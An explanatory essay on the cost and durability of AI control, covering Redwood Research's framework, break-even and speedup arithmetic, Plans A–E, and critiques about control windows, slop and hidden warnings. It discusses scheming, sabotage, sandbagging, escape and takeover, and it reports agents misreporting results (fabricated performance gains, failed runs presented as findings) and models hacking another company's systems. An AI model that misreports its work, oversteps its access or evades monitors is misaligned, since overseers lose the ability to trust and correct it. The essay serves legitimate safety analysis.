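# Whether AI control stays affordable as AI-run organizations grow and compete

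## What AI control costs, and what "affordable" means

AI control is a set of measures meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI system is misaligned (has aims its operators never intended) and tries to subvert the measures. These usually include automated monitoring, restrictions on what the system can access, and human review of its riskier actions. The other line of defence is alignment, which means giving an AI system aims that do not lead it to try to cause those outcomes. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that first worked out the control framework, treats the two as separate barriers in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, so a catastrophe would require both to fail.

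Banks have long vetted the people they hire, hoping to employ only honest ones, but they also assume that vetting will miss somebody. So a large transfer needs a second signature, a teller can pay out only a limited amount, and auditors check the books no matter who kept them. Vetting corresponds to alignment, and the signatures, limits and audits correspond to control. Redwood Research makes a similar comparison to security-minded companies, which plan on the assumption that some employees are working against them because it is too hard to guarantee that none are.

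A bank's auditor is roughly as clever as its tellers, but an AI system may become much more capable than the people and weaker AI systems that check it. Redwood Research concedes that this kind of control fails once the gap grows too wide, so it proposes control for early transformatively useful AI, meaning the first AI systems able to substantially cut the risk from later systems, mainly by speeding up research. It is concerned about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its operators to gain power later. The control window is the range of capability in which an AI system would be dangerous without control but people can still control it. The handoff is the point at which people stop checking AI systems' safety-relevant work and defer to it.

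The bank's controls also have costs. A manager spends time on the second signature, the customer waits for it, and the bank loses some good business because it exceeds a limit. The bank can tolerate these costs because its staff work at a human pace. They are harder to bear when an organization's AI systems produce far more than its people could ever read.

### How far real organizations are from running on AI

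An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do most of the work and make most routine decisions. A few businesses fit that definition in late 2026, but they are tiny and lose money. The large organizations that use AI most heavily still have people in charge.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is probably the best-documented of the large ones. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents worked at a time on the company's busiest internal platform, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. These are the company's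 own figures, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges risks in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. An AI developer is also a favourable setting for agents, because they are used mostly heavily in software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from a separate Anthropic analysis, that software engineering made up nearly half of all the actions that agents took with outside tools through Anthropic's public interface, and that other industries had barely started using them.

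Outside tests are less encouraging. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but the institute would have rejected or sent back all of their work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set up one experiment so badly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding. The exception was basic chart-making, which a model did well enough that Epoch dropped it from the test and now partly automates it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer releases, and none met the employee standard.

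Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a trial in which the research company Andon Labs had three models each start five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that the businesses made twelve sales in total and that all fifteen lost money, between $18 and $503 each. Many human founders would also be in the red after three days, so this is weak evidence about what the models could do with a year. But an AI agent did no better in a longer trial, in which Andon Labs put it in charge of a San Francisco shop with $100,000 and three human employees. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that it was down $62,000 after four months. Princeton researchers tested models in a simulated software company, and The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above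 starting capital* reports that only three finished 500 days with more cash than they started with, and that a simple rule with no AI beat nearly all the models.

The large AI-run organization is a projection. In Anthropic's version, as The Decoder summarizes it, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers, and the cost of checking it could determine how the organization runs.

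### The four parts of control overhead

Control overhead is the computing, staff time and delay that control adds, plus the useful work an organization forgoes because of restrictions. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, defines a narrower term, the "control tax", as the operational and financial cost of integrating control measures into AI pipelines. Lim argues that organizations renting a model from a vendor bear extra spending, delay, lost usefulness and leftover risk. Leftover risk is better counted only with the failures that control does not prevent, because also counting it as overhead would make control look worse than it is.

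AI control uses computing power that could go to other work. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic examines every action by the research and engineering agents before the action goes ahead, which meant more than a billion decisions in August 2026. The amount of computing power the monitor uses is not public, but Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power in its AI research and development, and about 12% in the AI-driven part. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls this "safety monitoring", but Mint and Business Today both describe it as safety work in general, so neither percentage measures how much computing power monitoring uses.

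Human review costs far more per item. Mint reports that Anthropic's systems pass only about 50 cases a week to people. Ordinary code review is a bigger burden, and The Decoder reports that it has become the bottleneck at the company. Not all of this review is a cost of control. Verification cost is what it costs people to establish that an AI system's work is correct and does what they intended, and it arises even when the system is well-meaning and merely makes mistakes. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, describes an agent acting as chief technology officer that reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. The journalist running the company estimated that his agents made up a tenth of what they told him. He would have had to check their reports even if he had no fear of scheming. Control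 overhead includes only the checking that an organization adds because its AI systems might be working against it, although in practice one reviewer often does both kinds of checking at once and nobody separates the costs.

Control can cause short or long delays. An agent usually loses only seconds when an action waits for a monitor, but those seconds add up if the agent takes thousands of steps in sequence. A developer that stops work to fix its safeguards loses much more time, and a delay of weeks matters if a rival keeps working. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

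The last part, forgone work, is what the AI system could have done without the restrictions. Redwood Research's list of control measures includes reducing what an AI system can do and know, handing some sub-tasks to a weaker but more trusted model, and not using the most powerful systems where their work is hard to oversee. Lim describes how a national payments operator that uses a vendor's model to sort disputes may have to narrow what the model can do, because the operator lacks the access it would need to monitor anything wider. Forgone work may be the largest of the four parts, and it is certainly the easiest to leave out of an estimate, because nobody is billed for it.

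### Affordable to whom

Redwood Research writes that controlling sufficiently powerful models would become "unaffordably inefficient", and elsewhere in the same essay refers to an unaffordable drop in competitiveness. Efficiency and competitiveness are different standards for what is affordable, and the interest of everyone outside the organization is a third.

The profit test compares what control costs an organization with the losses it prevents for that organization. The survival test is whether the organization can bear the overhead of control while competing with rivals that go without it. The social test is the same as the profit test, but it counts losses to everyone, including people who never dealt with the organization.

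An organization can easily pass the social test and still choose not to implement control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the oversight of AI research that an organization needs, the oversight it is able to carry out, and the oversight it achieves, because a company with ample capacity may forgo oversight to save money or time. The paper avoids naming a correct level of oversight because different actors would trade safety against productivity differently.

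### The break-even condition

A little algebra shows how far apart the profit test and the social test can lie. Let V be the value of an organization's output in a year and c the share of V that control overhead uses up. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a severe failure without control, p₁ the chance with control, and L the loss if the failure happens. Without control, the organization can expect to produce V − p₀L a year, net of failures. With control it can expect (1 − c)V − p₁L. Control is worth having if

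(1 − c)V − p₁L ≥ V − p₀L.

Subtracting V from both sides and rearranging gives cV ≤ (p₀ − p₁)L, and dividing by V gives the condition:

c ≤ (p₀ − p₁)L / V.

In words, the overhead must not exceed the expected loss that control prevents, as a share of output. For an army or a public agency, V is the value of the work done, which has no market price.

Suppose a firm produces $10 billion a year, and control cuts its yearly chance of a severe failure from 2% to 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities. If a failure would cost the firm $5 billion, the 1.5-point reduction saves it an expected $75 million a year, which justifies spending up to 0.75% of output on control. If the same failure would cost society $200 billion, the expected saving is $3 billion a year, which justifies spending up to 30%. If control costs 10% of output, or $1 billion a year, it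 is worth it for society but loses the firm money. The firm would have to bear about $67 billion of the loss from a failure to break even.

The result is sensitive to how well control works, which is hard to know. In one kind of test, a team plays a scheming AI system and looks for ways past the safeguards. If such a test put the chance of catastrophe below 1% for a system that is actually scheming, Redwood Research would still guess that the real chance is 5% to 20%, because the test can miss things. The table shows how a much smaller error affects the example.

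| Who bears the loss | Highest justified overhead if control cuts the risk to 0.5% | If control cuts it only to 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm ($5 billion) | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Society ($200 billion) | 30% | 10% |

With the weaker version of control, a 10% overhead barely breaks even for society. The condition also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to the average loss, but most people would pay more than that to avoid a disaster. For a loss on the scale of human extinction, no dollar figure for L means much, and the social test depends on whether control lowers the risk by an amount that can be reliably estimated.

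The survival test depends on rivals, so it does not follow from this formula. Suppose the same firm earns a margin of 8% before paying for control, and a competitor without control keeps it from raising prices. A 10% overhead turns a profit of $800 million into a loss of $200 million. The competitor runs a 2% risk of severe failure each year, but it has about an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one, so a failure may not come in time to help the careful firm.

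Disagreements about whether control is affordable are mostly about three things. The first is whether the cost, c, stays roughly level as AI systems do more of the work or climbs because people have to check more of it. The second is how long control works. As AI systems approach the top of the control window, p₁ rises towards p₀, and the justified overhead shrinks to nothing whatever the stakes. The third is whether control can survive competition in the range where society gains from it but the firm does not, which in the example runs from 0.75% to 30%.

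## The case for control as an interim measure

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, who made the case for control at Redwood Research in 2024, are fairly optimistic about what control would cost and how long it would work, but less optimistic that AI companies would bother with it. A company would use control to get research from AI systems it does not trust, and that research would have to produce something better than control, most obviously a way to align more capable systems.

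Their main reason for not relying on alignment from the start is that nobody knows how to check for it. A scheming AI system would behave well in tests to look aligned, so good behaviour is weak evidence about its aims. To check for control, a company only needs to find out what the system can do against the safeguards, which people can test directly. In the AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), Greenblatt adds that people can imagine specific ways for things to go wrong, whereas it is hard to know how an AI system represents its intentions or what would change them.

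Redwood Research sets a lower standard for control than the word may suggest. It counts control as a success if a company catches an AI system trying to cause a catastrophe before it manages to, because a company with clear proof of misalignment is far more likely to shut the system down. Control then has to work only until the first serious attempt fails. If the company instead patched the problem and kept using the system, control would have to meet a much higher standard, because it would also need to stop later attempts.

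### Why AI might become useful before it becomes uncontrollable

The argument depends on three capability thresholds. An AI system is very dangerous if, without countermeasures, it could cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects). It is transformatively useful if it could make later AI systems much safer, probably by speeding up research and development by a large factor, "perhaps 30x". It is uncontrollable if it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging tests of them, that no company could feasibly control it.

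Redwood Research expects companies to build systems that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build uncontrollable ones. If uncontrollable systems came first, control would be pointless, because any system a company could control would be too weak to help much.

AI systems will probably become dangerous at around the same time as they become useful, so a company cannot expect to get useful work from a system too weak to be a threat. Redwood Research takes its idea of useful work from a list by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy. The list includes aligning more powerful systems, finding and patching security holes, detecting rogue AI systems and helping to enforce international agreements. To do these things quickly, an AI system would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans, skill at writing software, and an understanding of its own situation.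 The same abilities would probably let it survive on its own and gather power.

An AI system can be useful while people can still understand its work, however. One about as capable as a top human scientist would probably be useful enough, because a company could run a huge number of copies cheaply and at high speed. Control would fail against systems with what Redwood Research calls "qualitatively wildly superhuman" skills, meaning that a team of people could not understand or reproduce what the system did even with months of work and good tools. Such skills are harmless in most areas, such as playing Go, but they are a serious problem in hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments, where people might approve something harmful because they could not see what was wrong with it.

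Redwood Research expects ability in those areas to rise roughly in step with general ability, unless developers train for it specifically. If so, a system with the general ability of a top scientist might be an excellent hacker but still one that people could understand. The evidence is thin. It is mostly that language models have broadly human-like strengths and weaknesses across large tasks such as programming and research, and Redwood Research concedes that this observation rests on few data points. A model that was far better at hacking than at research could become uncontrollable before it was very useful.

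Some valuable work may also be impossible to separate from a dangerous skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a general-purpose AI system that has learned to design proteins. Its designs might work well in early tests for reasons nobody understands, and people would have no good way to tell whether one was harmful. Control cannot solve this unless the system does the work in a more understandable way. A developer could instead keep the protein skill in a separate, narrow model, or train two versions of the general system and keep the one that designs proteins away from anything it could misuse. Either choice restricts how the company uses its AI, and the work it forgoes adds to the control overhead.

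An AI system without wildly superhuman skill in a dangerous area is in a weak position. The people who build the safeguards can spend months on them, try attacks and learn from the ones that fail. The system knows much less about the safeguards and cannot practise against them, and a single failed attempt may expose it. Redwood Research compares this with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects very large holdings from thieves who can try again after each failure. Redwood thinks controlling AI is probably harder overall, but that the AI system's lack of second chances gives defenders a real advantage.

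This is the least rigorous part of the case. Redwood Research admits that its optimism comes mostly from thinking through many situations, and that every control technique it has considered fails under some conditions. The case also relies on some AI systems being too weak to scheme. In 2024 Redwood was confident that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, was not scheming, so companies could use it to help monitor stronger systems. Redwood would be "much more pessimistic" if every model above the level of GPT-3 were secretly colluding.

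Control's reliance on trusted people and weaker models also makes it "unaffordably inefficient" for sufficiently powerful systems, and eventually nobody can reliably tell whether it is working. That could happen early if useful AI systems need long stretches of reasoning that people cannot read. Redwood Research thinks control could cope with unreadable reasoning equivalent to about three months of human thought on some tasks, but not 1,000 years of it.

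### The 10% guess

In 2024, Redwood Research thought that controlling the models of the time would take few resources, because they were not capable enough to carry out sneaky plans. It expected control to take more resources as models became more capable. It guessed that control would take "maybe 10%" of a company's resources by the time AI assistance had doubled the company's speed, but warns that a good estimate is hard to give before people have seriously tried to make control efficient.

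Suppose a company's rate of progress is proportional to the resources it devotes to making progress. AI assistance raises the company's speed from 1 to 2, and spending 10% of its resources on control lowers that to 1.8. The company is still much better off than it would be without AI. It needs about 13 months and 10 days to do what a rival with the same AI and no control does in a year, so a six-week lead would cover the difference.

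That makes control look affordable even on the survival test, but the guess is for a share of resources, which may not include delay or forgone work. It also applies to a company that AI has made twice as fast, whereas a transformatively useful system might speed up research by a factor of 30. Redwood Research gives no estimate for control at that level, although its argument depends most on control there.

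### Why much faster AI saves less time than it seems to

A company that controls a useful AI system will be tempted to replace it with a more powerful one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that the company would often gain less than it expects, because some delays do not shrink as AI gets faster. They apply Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes.

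Let S be the time needed to set up control and other safety measures, R the time the research would take without AI, and k the factor by which AI speeds it up. The total time is

T = S + R/k.

Redwood Research supposes that a company wants to do research that would make all earlier human work on the problem obsolete. The research would take 30 years without AI, and setup takes 3 months. With a 30-fold speedup, the research takes 1 year and the whole project takes 15 months. With a 3,000-fold speedup, the research takes less than 4 days, but setup still takes 3 months. The company therefore finishes less than five times sooner with an AI that is a hundred times faster, and it has to rely on a system that is probably much more dangerous.

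The same calculation has different implications for a company with a reckless rival that skips the setup. If both have a 30-fold speedup, the rival finishes in 12 months and the careful company in 15, so the careful company can stay ahead with a lead of just over 3 months. If both have a 3,000-fold speedup, the rival finishes in under 4 days, and setup takes up about 96% of the careful company's time. Fixed delays are a good reason for everyone to stop at moderately powerful AI, but they also make skipping control more tempting if anyone goes further.

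The result also depends heavily on how much AI speeds up safety research in particular. If AI made that research three times faster, the 30 years of work would take 10 years, and the 3 months of setup would hardly matter. Such a small speedup is plausible if much of the work is hard to check, because people would have to review it slowly before relying on it.

### How much time there would be

Redwood Research thinks that if developers build more powerful AI as fast as they can, there may be only 6 months or a year between the first controllable, transformatively useful system and the first uncontrollable one. It thinks this is reasonably likely to be too short. The example project would take 15 months, so it would not be finished in time.

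The plan therefore requires companies to hold off on building uncontrollable systems. Redwood Research expected in 2024 that a small group of leading developers would by default reach transformatively useful AI 1 to 3 years before others posed a large risk. If they all used control and declined to build uncontrollable systems, they could use that lead for research. A 3-year lead would leave 21 months to spare after the 15-month project, while a 1-year lead would run out 3 months before the project finished.

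Redwood Research also hopes to lengthen the delay. Useful AI systems could help evaluate risks, enforce government policy and track computing power, which might make restrictions easier to accept. Political support could lengthen the delay directly, although it is probably somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power. With enough political support, the world might wait decades before building wildly superhuman AI, because AI at the level of top scientists could solve many problems in the meantime.

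A company's largest sacrifice under this plan may be choosing not to build a more powerful system. The 10% guess does not seem to include that. A company could easily spare a tenth of its resources and still be unwilling to delay that system for a year while a competitor caught up.

### Ten people and 3% of the computing power

Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not expect every company to be careful, and their later work is largely about what control could achieve without much support. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris describes four regimes that an AI developer might be in:

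- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try hard to subvert its safety measures. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting this standard.
- In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the developer cares about the risk but is in such a hurry that it cannot implement safeguards carefully.
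- In the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime, the developer is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and would be just as unhappy to lose to that enemy as to see AI take over.

The ten people work for a rushed, unreasonable developer. They are seriously worried about misalignment, while the rest of the company pays lip service to it. They can do roughly what they like as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Their safety measures must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes another team's work harder. The ten can still use complicated methods if only their own team has to deal with the complexity.

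The 3% is the ten people's budget, whereas the earlier 10% was a guess at the resources needed to maintain control. If both figures are about right, and computing power is a fair guide to resources in general, the ten people have less than a third of what they need. Shlegeris claims that they could substantially reduce the risk, not that they could make the company safe. He also claims that people outside could help by developing, in advance, safety techniques that require few resources.

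Several replies to *Ten people on the inside* question even this. One commenter starts from 1% of the company's computing power, since ten people would be 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, then cuts the figure to about 0.3% because safety work uses less computing power than training new models and the company would value it less than its other research. The commenter adds that a well-chosen group might get 1%. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go above 1% replies that some of the work, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally, is so obviously reasonable that the team could justify asking for more. Another participant doubts that a company would give 3% of its computing power to a topic it does not care about, and notes that OpenAI promised a large share to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, and then withdrew it.

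The size of the budget may matter less than the requirement to burden nobody. Shlegeris's critic, who suggested the 0.3% figure, thinks a team could do useful safety work with that amount, but objects that "approximately zero useful things" leave everyone else's work undisturbed. In a large company, even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. The critic allows a partial exception for reviewing records of what AI systems did, which would inconvenience some people but probably not many. Reviewing actions afterwards disrupts work less than holding them up for approval, but it cannot stop an action whose harm is immediate.

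These replies are opinions about an imagined company, given by people with experience of AI companies, and nobody has tested the figures. The critic with the lowest estimate also admits they may be generalizing too much from Google, where the systems are unusually complicated. Still, the objection to measures that burden nobody is hard to dismiss, because control consists mostly of review, restrictions and delay, which normally burden the people who use the AI.

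### Plans A to D

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political will there is and how much time it provides. It also includes a Plan E, for when almost nobody is making an effort. The lead times below come from an AI-generated abstract of the post.

| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
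| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | None given |
| E | Almost nobody, so the priority is to build political will | None given |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, but the gap shows how much he thinks the risk depends on the resources and time available. He also concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

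The lead times are much shorter than Redwood Research expected in 2024, when it predicted a delay of 1 to 3 years by default. In Greenblatt's scheme, a lead of that length falls under Plan B and requires the US government to secure it. A company that has to rely on its own lead now has months. The two estimates are not exactly comparable, since the earlier one measures the time before other developers pose a large risk.

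Plan C assumes a lead of 2 to 9 months, which is too short for the 15-month project. A 2-month lead would end before the 3 months of setup were complete. A 9-month lead would leave 6 months for research, which at a 30-fold speedup equals 15 years of work, half of what the example requires. The company could leave more time for research by setting up its safeguards before the useful AI arrives. Later versions of Plan C allow for a lead of 1 to 12 months, which is still less than the project needs.

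The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has published a more ambitious proposal. In its scenario *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Ten years would be ample for the project in the example, and almost enough even if AI sped up safety research only threefold.

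A company with only months available cannot expect to finish the research under human supervision, so Plan C aims for a rapid handoff to AI systems, which Greenblatt accepts might be "janky". In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he argues that avoiding a handoff becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI improves, and that control eventually becomes infeasible anyway. He would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, because more capable ones are more likely to be scheming and harder to oversee. Even systems no more capable than top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people.

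If that handoff starts well, Greenblatt tentatively gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as a month. This would make even a short period of control very valuable. But his essay mostly sets aside scheming, which is the reason for having control. He also says a rushed handoff poses "huge risks" and would much prefer to gain more time.

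A company may also have to give up control before it has solved that problem. A commenter on *Types of handoff to AIs*, apparently Greenblatt, thinks it may well be right to hand over trust while there is still "a serious chance" that the AI systems are scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. For example, a rival with no safeguards could be close behind. Under Plan C, the company's lead over its rivals could therefore determine when control ends, whether or not the research is finished.

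## The objection that control fails before it has paid off

Some critics think control would achieve too little even if it cost almost nothing. Under the break-even condition, the overhead a company can justify depends on the expected loss that control prevents, so a critic can accept everything Greenblatt and Shlegeris say about costs and still conclude that control offers very little protection. The main danger may come from later systems that nobody can control, or control may stop working soon after it starts to matter. Control may also hide the failures that would have made people take the danger seriously.

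### Bad research that looks good

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that scheming by early transformatively useful AI accounts for only a small part of the risk from AI. He expects those systems to be about as capable as people. Most of the danger comes later, from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), which he thinks will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone works out how to align it first. The most important job for the early systems, he argues, is to help solve that alignment problem, and they can fail at it without any hostile intent.

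In the story he considers most typical, a company asks its AI for alignment research and gets "slop", poor work that looks fine at first glance. The company cannot safely test the work by building a superintelligence, and its researchers have spent their careers on weaker systems, so they mistake the slop for a solution and go ahead. In some versions, the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments for their favourite ideas. In others, it produces a good solution, but a large organization waters it down before using it. Control would not help in any of these cases, because they can happen even if the company is certain that its AI is not scheming.

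A commenter objects that if the AI were also solving famous problems in physics, people would know it could do better than slop. The reply, apparently from Wentworth, is that the same system could solve those problems and still produce slop. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that evaluators approve of. Where answers are hard to check, an answer that appeals to evaluators' predictable biases can score higher than a correct one. GPT-6 Astra's behavior in Epoch AI's tests fit this pattern on a small scale when it presented failed runs as a finding, although Epoch's staff caught the mistake.

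### Putting numbers on the two stages

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay turned the argument into a simple model. Let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe from early systems and r₂ the risk from superintelligence. Humanity has to get through both stages, so

chance of survival = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

The commenter supposes that the early risk, r₁, is 10% and the later risk, r₂, is 99%, which gives a 0.9% chance of survival. Spending a billion dollars on control would halve the early risk, while spending the same amount on alignment would cut the later risk to 98%. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with a later risk of 5%, which the alignment money would halve.

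| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra spending | With a billion dollars for control | With a billion dollars for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.25% | 87.75% |

Alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival as control does when the later risk is 99%, but about half as much when it is 5%. This is because each change roughly doubles the odds of getting through a stage. Doubling the odds multiplies overall survival by 2/(1 + p), where p is the chance of getting through that stage before the change, so the gain is larger when p is smaller. Money therefore does more good in the riskier stage if it improves the odds equally well in both, but nobody has measured whether it does.

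Wentworth thinks 2% to 20% is a sensible range for the chance that early AI systems scheme successfully. His conclusion holds only if the later risk is higher than that, and he thinks it is far higher. Someone who expects the early systems to solve alignment if they do honest work should draw the opposite conclusion. The commenter who built the model did not treat it as a case against control, because even the smaller gain in the first row seemed well worth a billion dollars.

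In the model, the two stages are also separate, but in his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris mostly gives reasons to think they are connected. He accepts that the essay describes control's main limitations reasonably well, but he doesn't think it justifies giving control less than about 20% of all AI safety research effort. If a scheming AI escaped, developers might feel forced to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have avoided. If it stayed and sabotaged alignment research, the slop problem would probably become much harder to solve. He counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, but concedes that his group had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes.

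These links between the stages matter a lot when the later risk is high. Suppose control halves the early risk from 10% to 5% and also cuts the later risk from 99% to 98.9% by preventing sabotage. The chance of surviving both stages rises from 0.9% to about 1.05%, and roughly two thirds of that gain comes from the small cut in the later risk.

Wentworth's goal for the early systems may also be too ambitious. Several commenters think these systems would only need to help build successors that are at least as trustworthy as people and capable enough to take over the safety work, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Greenblatt has this handoff in mind. One commenter found the argument persuasive but was still nervous, because the ways to justify that much trust seem to involve the most unsolved research.

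Another objection is that if control makes AI systems useful for research, companies will also use them to build superintelligence faster. Suppose that, without AI, alignment would take 30 years and superintelligence 20. A tenfold speedup for both cuts these to 3 and 2 years, so alignment still arrives too late. Shlegeris answers that this objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, and that he never offered control as a complete plan. Another commenter suggests that a scheming AI would find it easier to sabotage safety research, where success is harder to measure, so preventing sabotage could help safety more than it helps the race to superintelligence. That seems plausible, but it is a weak reason to expect alignment to make up a gap of years. The objection is a good reason to think that control must be combined with a delay in building stronger systems,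 which Redwood Research also recommends.

About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth is confident partly because people might still be able to catch scheming by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Events in 2026 have made that assumption less safe.

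### How wide the control window is

Alec Harris, who writes about AI safety on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that early AI systems could do valuable alignment work, but doubts that control would keep them in check for long enough. In his example, which uses invented "intelligence points", an AI needs 200 points to take over the world if nobody has done any work on control, and 225 if a reasonable set of control measures is in place. Control makes a difference only while the strongest AI is within this 25-point control window.

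A growth rate converts the window's length from points into months. If AI gains 5 points a month, the window lasts 5 months. Redwood Research's 15-month example project would fit inside the window only if AI gained no more than about 1.7 points a month. Harris wants the window to come late as well as last long, because more capable systems would do alignment research faster while it was open.

He thinks the window is narrow because taking over the world is hard. An AI would have to escape, gain power and defeat human resistance, so any system that could do it must already be very capable. Each improvement in control then has to work against an even stronger opponent. Alignment researchers work with training methods and data, which do not plan against them in the same way. He also expects the window to close early because he thinks AI systems will probably be fairly good at the particular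 skills needed to defeat safeguards.

Harris expects alignment to hold for longer. He thinks models that learn mainly by imitating human text are fairly easy to keep aligned, and that it would take a great deal of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to change that. If he is right, AI systems may well still be aligned throughout the control window, and control would have little to prevent. However, PulseAugur's *AI models likely to develop power-seeking behavior with advanced training* summarizes another of his essays, in which he predicts that developers will increasingly use reward-based training on long tasks and that this will push models towards seeking power. He therefore expects developers to weaken the protection he relies on.

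Harris estimates that 5% to 6% of technical AI safety researchers work on control and 20% to 25% on alignment, a ratio of roughly 1 to 4. He judges extra work on control to be about a quarter as valuable as extra work on alignment, doubles that value because fewer people work on control, and recommends about eight alignment researchers for every control researcher. He would recruit the extra alignment researchers from other fields rather than from control, and he does not think being off by a factor of two would be a serious mistake.

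Others reach very different ratios from similar reasoning. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, guesses that his readers should split close to 50/50 between alignment and control. A commenter who agrees with much of Harris's argument prefers three or four alignment researchers for each one in control, partly because AI companies already have commercial reasons to work on alignment. These ratios concern where researchers should work. Whether a company should run existing control measures is a separate question, and Harris does not suggest switching them off.

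The strongest objection to the 200-point figure is that control becomes useful before an AI can take over the world. A weaker system could still have harmful long-term aims and act on them by sabotaging alignment research, holding back its best work or running copies of itself that nobody monitors. If people stop it, the next generation of AI systems may be better aligned or in a worse position to escape. The window would then start lower on Harris's scale. If these problems began at 150 points, it would be 75 points wide instead of 25.

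The upper end may also be too low. One commenter argues that an AI is much more dangerous once it has somewhere to plan unmonitored, and that companies can probably prevent this. Harris asked why this would be easier than preventing other kinds of sabotage. The commenter replied that it isn't especially easy, but control in general is powerful when people can examine an AI's actions and keep it from thinking in secret. This defence assumes that people can follow what the AI is thinking.

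Another commenter disputes Harris's comparison of the obstacles to control and alignment, arguing that alignment also has a powerful process working against it. Training optimizes an AI for whatever its developers reward, including any mistakes in how they specified what they wanted. The commenter would rather work against the AI than against the training process. Harris also worries that tests of control could mislead, because a scheming AI may use strategies quite unlike those the testers tried. A commenter answers that companies can run the tests when it matters, on the actual system in its actual setting, but the testers may still not think of everything the AI might try.

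These arguments suggest that 25 points is too narrow, mainly because preventing sabotage by weaker systems is valuable. They give much weaker support to the claim that control will last until a transformatively useful AI has finished its work.

### Whether control hides the warnings

In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), Kulveit argues that control could suppress the moderate failures that would otherwise prompt a stronger response. A serious but survivable disaster caused by a misaligned AI might lead governments and companies to slow down. If control quietly prevents the disaster, they may carry on until they build a system that control cannot stop. The argument is most convincing for attempts that the rest of society would have defeated anyway, because control then prevents limited harm but also removes a useful warning.

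In the two-stage model, if control halves the early risk from 10% to 5%, the overall chance of survival rises by a little over 5% in relative terms. Control does more harm than good if complacency lowers the chance of surviving superintelligence by more than about that proportion. Complacency would have to double a later risk of 5% to 10% to cancel the benefit, but it would only have to raise a later risk of 99% to about 99.05%. Kulveit's objection is therefore most serious for people who share Wentworth's pessimism about the later stage.

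A commenter on Wentworth's essay had raised a similar worry, and the reply was that it applies to alignment research too, since any safety measure that works will prevent some alarming failures. The commenter partly agreed but said that much alignment research also makes progress on the underlying problem, whereas control is a stopgap that could either give more time to solve that problem or hide it until it is too late.

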